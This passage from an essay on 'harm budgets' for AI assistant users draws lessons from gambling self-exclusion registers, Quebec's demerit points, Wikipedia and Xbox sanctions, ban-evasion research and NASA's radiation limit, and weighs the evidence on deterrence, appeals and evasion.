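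In *Gambling Despite Nationwide Self-Exclusion*, Håkansson and Widinghoff (2020) surveyed 997 people who had gambled online at least ten times in the past year. Sixty-five had used the national self-exclusion register, and 25 of them (38%) had gambled while excluded. Not all of the 25 had evaded the register. Nine had played land-based lotteries, and the register does not cover lottery tickets sold in shops. One person believed the exclusion applied only to casino games. Thirteen had played at online casinos, which an excluded person can normally do only on an unlicensed site or under someone else's name.

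In a follow-up survey from May 2022, 49% of self-excluded respondents had gambled anyway (Håkansson and Komzia, 2023, *Self-exclusion and breaching of self-exclusion from gambling*). The increase from the first survey may not be real. The second survey also included occasional gamblers, the register had existed for two years longer, and both groups were small enough for chance to explain the difference. The breakdown by type of gambling is also doubtful. Of the 65 people who gambled while excluded, 40 had played at online casinos, which the paper reports as 82% instead of 62%.

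The figure is higher among people in treatment. *Nationwide, Multioperator Self-Exclusion and Psychiatric Comorbidity in Patients with Gambling Disorder* (Miles, Rothschild and colleagues, 2023) examined the records of a clinic in Malmö. Of 114 patients who had excluded themselves, at least 67 gambled during the exclusion. Forty used unregistered sites and 14 used another person's identity. People whom the register stopped from gambling had less reason to come to the clinic, so these figures are a poor guide to gamblers in general. They still show that some people with a serious problem will get around even a national system based on official identities.

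An exclusion that people can evade may still help them. For *Exploring the Users’ Perspective of the Nationwide Self-Exclusion Service for Gambling Disorder*, Tjernberg, Helgesson and colleagues (2025) interviewed 15 people who had used the Swedish register, six of whom had gambled on foreign sites while excluded. Many said they felt calmer during the exclusion, and one said they could relax because the decision was out of their hands. This relief depends on having chosen the exclusion, so a user who asked an assistant for a three-month break might feel it, but a user whom the company locked out probably would not.

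Several of the people interviewed disliked how abruptly the exclusion ended. Advertising started again and they could gamble without restriction on the first day, which some had been waiting for. They suggested a notice period, a telephone call or a deposit limit for everyone who returns. Others wanted a link to counselling, because the exclusion kept them from gambling without treating the reason they gambled. A company that restores a user's harm budget could similarly contact the user first and return functions gradually.

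### Demerit points in Quebec

Quebec's demerit points are more like a harm budget for misuse, because the authorities impose the limit and drivers reach it by breaking rules. The average offence adds 2.4 points, so a driver loses their licence after about six offences in two years. A quarter of drivers then fail their first attempt at the exam to get it back.

Pinquet and colleagues followed about 41,000 licences and estimated how the risk of a new violation or accident varied with the number of points. They allowed for characteristics such as age, sex, place of residence and earlier suspensions. The figures below, calculated from their estimates, compare drivers who have points with drivers who have none.

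| Points in the last two years | Relative risk of a violation | Relative risk of an accident |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 4 | 2.21 | 1.64 |
| 7 | 2.65 | 1.82 |
| 8 | 2.40 | 2.09 |
| 9 | 2.15 | 2.22 |
| 10 | 2.19 | 2.32 |
| 11 | 2.47 | 1.69 |
| 12 | 1.46 | 2.25 |
| 13–14 | 1.77 | 1.25 |

A driver's risk of another violation rises with the number of points up to seven and is lower at every total above that. It falls by 19% when a driver goes from seven points to nine. Worse drivers collect more points, so the risk would keep rising if the threat of losing the licence had no effect. The threat must reduce the risk by more than 19%, because drivers with nine points are, on average, worse drivers than those with seven.

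Quebec's public insurer also warns drivers when they pass seven points, so some of the change may come from the warning. Only 1.4% of drivers had more than seven points, and the figures for eleven points and above are based on very few drivers.

Accident risk did not fall in the same way, and kept rising up to ten points. Pinquet and colleagues suggest that drivers near the limit may watch for speed traps without driving more safely, although the accident data also include crashes that were not the driver's fault. Users close to exhausting a harm budget could similarly reword their requests until the filter missed them. The company would see fewer deductions from their budgets and might wrongly conclude that harm had fallen.

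Small penalties may influence more people than the distant threat of suspension. In December 1992, Quebec began basing an insurance premium on drivers' demerit points. Drivers with up to three points paid 50 Canadian dollars every two years, and those with fifteen or more paid 398. Violations fell by about 15%, and the drop varied little with a driver's points. The reform applied to everyone at once, so there was no comparison group, and other changes may have contributed. For an assistant, a mild consequence such as an extra confirmation step might also work long before the budget ran out, but it would inconvenience every user whose budget had been charged by mistake.

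These results concern deterrence among people who still had a licence. They do not show how many drivers stayed off the road after losing it.

### Blocks and strikes

Wikipedia's moderators can indefinitely block accounts that exist only to cause damage, while temporary blocks are for editors who break a rule but may still be valuable contributors. Chang and Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil (2019), in *Trajectories of Blocked Community Members*, studied 6,026 editors after their first temporary block for offences such as personal attacks or repeatedly undoing other people's edits. All had been active for at least a month. Within six months, 30% had stopped taking part in discussions, a third of them during the block.

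The paper gives two figures for how many of these editors reoffended within six months, 18% in the introduction and 38.5% in the analysis. The second is more plausible, because moderators eventually blocked 52.3% of them again, half of those within 32 days, so about 26% must have reoffended in roughly the first month.

Editors blocked for more than a day were about as likely to offend again as those blocked for less time, but more likely to leave within a month (30% compared with 24%). Moderators may give longer blocks to worse offenders, which could hide some benefit. Even so, the result does not support the idea that a harsher lock-out teaches people to behave better.

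Moderators shortened the block on appeal for 15% of editors, typically by 22 hours. These editors and those who apologised were significantly less likely to reoffend, while those who challenged the moderators reoffended more often. Chang and Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil think that people follow rules more willingly when they see the system as fair. Moderators may instead have picked the editors who were going to behave anyway, since they usually grant an appeal when the person admits the offence and promises convincingly not to repeat it.

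Either explanation supports a reset after review, because the editors who got a second chance mostly used it well. Wikipedia's process accepts an apology as well as a claim of innocence, but it is unclear whether the appeals at OpenAI and Anthropic do. A reviewer needs to hear from the person, because their past activity alone is a weak guide to whether they will reoffend. Using only how long and how actively people had taken part before the block, Chang and Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil correctly predicted who would reoffend 60.6% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

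Xbox (2023) introduced a system in which each strike suspends the player from social features for some time and expires automatically after six months. Two strikes bring a one-day suspension and four bring seven days, according to Wccftech's *Xbox Introduces a New “Strike” System for Toxic Players*. At eight, the player loses features such as messaging, party chat and multiplayer for a year. PC Gamer's *Microsoft's new online rules give cheaters and trolls 7 second chances* adds that players can appeal against a strike.

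This is a form of degraded service, because it removes the features through which a player can harm others. It also allows steady misbehaviour. Old strikes expire, so a player who gets one a month never reaches eight.

Windows Report's *Does the Xbox strike system work?* quotes Xbox as saying, without giving a figure, that players typically stop behaving badly after one enforcement. Counting repeat offences by account cannot show whether players who appear to stop have learned better behaviour, left the service or opened another account.

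### How banned users come back

The best data on ban evasion also come from Wikipedia. In *Characterizing, Detecting, and Predicting Online Ban Evasion*, Niverthi, Verma and Kumar (2022) started from groups of accounts that moderators had traced to the same person. They found 8,551 people or organisations that had opened a new account after a ban and had that one banned too. These evaders returned 32,661 times in total, or almost four times each on average. Half of the new accounts appeared within about five days of the ban, though some people waited years.

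Half of the new accounts were gone within three and a half days, while the original accounts had lasted a median of 18 days. But 32% of the new accounts lasted longer than the original. Their owners tended to swear less than before and to choose a less similar username, while still editing many of the same pages.

Nobody can calculate from these data how many banned people evade their bans, because the data include only evaders who misbehaved again and whom moderators caught. Niverthi and colleagues cite a figure from Reddit that moderators there identify only 10% of evaders. The data leave out people who returned and caused no further trouble. A ban on the person forbids these returns too, but they don't harm other users.

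Before their first ban, evaders had typically been active on Wikipedia for 18 days and made 15 edits, compared with four hours and three edits for banned users who did not come back. This fits the earlier reasoning that people return when renewed access is worth more to them than the trouble of getting it. It also suggests that the people who most often return after an assistant permanently refuses them will be those who used it most, including some who depend on it.

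Niverthi and colleagues also trained a model to recognise returning users after only three edits, without using network addresses or other personal details. Given one evader and one harmless newcomer, it ranked the evader as more suspicious 85% of the time. That accuracy helps moderators decide which accounts to check first, but it is far too low for automatic bans, because harmless newcomers vastly outnumber evaders. An AI company could compare writing style and topics in the same way, but it would have to analyse every new user's private conversations to find the few who had been banned.

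Some banned users go to another service. Niverthi and colleagues cite a study of people who joined Gab, a rival network, after Twitter banned them for toxic behaviour. They became more active there but lost their audience. Someone who switches chatbots has no audience to lose, so a ban from a single company should deter them less.

### A lifetime limit on radiation

NASA's limit on radiation is a true lifetime budget, meant to protect the person who uses it up. An astronaut's total dose from spaceflight must stay below 600 millisieverts over a career, regardless of age or sex. The risk of cancer grows with the total dose, so a good record or a long rest does not restore any of the budget.

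NASA can act before the budget is empty by estimating the dose of a planned mission and comparing it with what the astronaut has left. An astronaut with too little left cannot fly that mission but can still train others or work in mission control. Reaching the limit doesn't count as misconduct, and it rules out only the activity that adds to the dose.

An assistant could likewise stop only the conversations that feed someone's delusions, but these would be harder to separate from other conversations. While an astronaut who stays on the ground receives no dose from spaceflight, a person with delusions can bring them into a conversation about anything.

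### Where the comparison fails

Norsk Tipping can state a customer's losses to the krone, but the charges in a harm budget are estimates, so appeals are much easier in the older systems. A gambler can check a disputed loss against a bank statement and a driver can contest an offence in court, but a user charged 0.02 units of harm has nothing to check the figure against.

Even exact records don't measure harm exactly. A loss of 5,000 kroner is trivial for one gambler and means unpaid rent for another. Driving records miss offences the police don't see. Pinquet and colleagues note that recorded violations in Quebec stayed fairly steady from the mid-1980s to the mid-1990s while accidents declined, probably because the police were catching a larger share of offenders. Similarly, a better filter would make harm budgets run out sooner even if users behaved no worse. The company would need to adjust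 old and new deductions so that a unit meant the same thing from year to year.

People are also bad at tracking their own totals. Forrest and McHale cite a study that asked 514 customers of an Australian betting site how much they had won or lost there in the past thirty days. Only 4.1% came within 10% of the true figure. An invisible score that built up over years of conversations would be even harder to follow.

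The gambling systems rely on official identities, which AI companies generally do not require. They also cover a whole market, either because one company has a monopoly or because the state makes all licensed companies check the same register. Even so, the Swedish patients got around the register, mainly through foreign sites. A competitor's AI assistant is easier to turn to than a foreign gambling site because it is legal and often free.

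The consequences of losing access also differ. A gambler who has to stop usually saves money. Losing a driving licence is a closer parallel, because people need to get to work. Pinquet and colleagues estimated from drivers' behaviour that avoiding a suspension was worth between 700 and 1,178 Canadian dollars to them, assuming they discounted the future at 3% a year. The estimate depends heavily on that rate and on the response to the 1992 reform, and it does not include harm to the drivers' families or employers.
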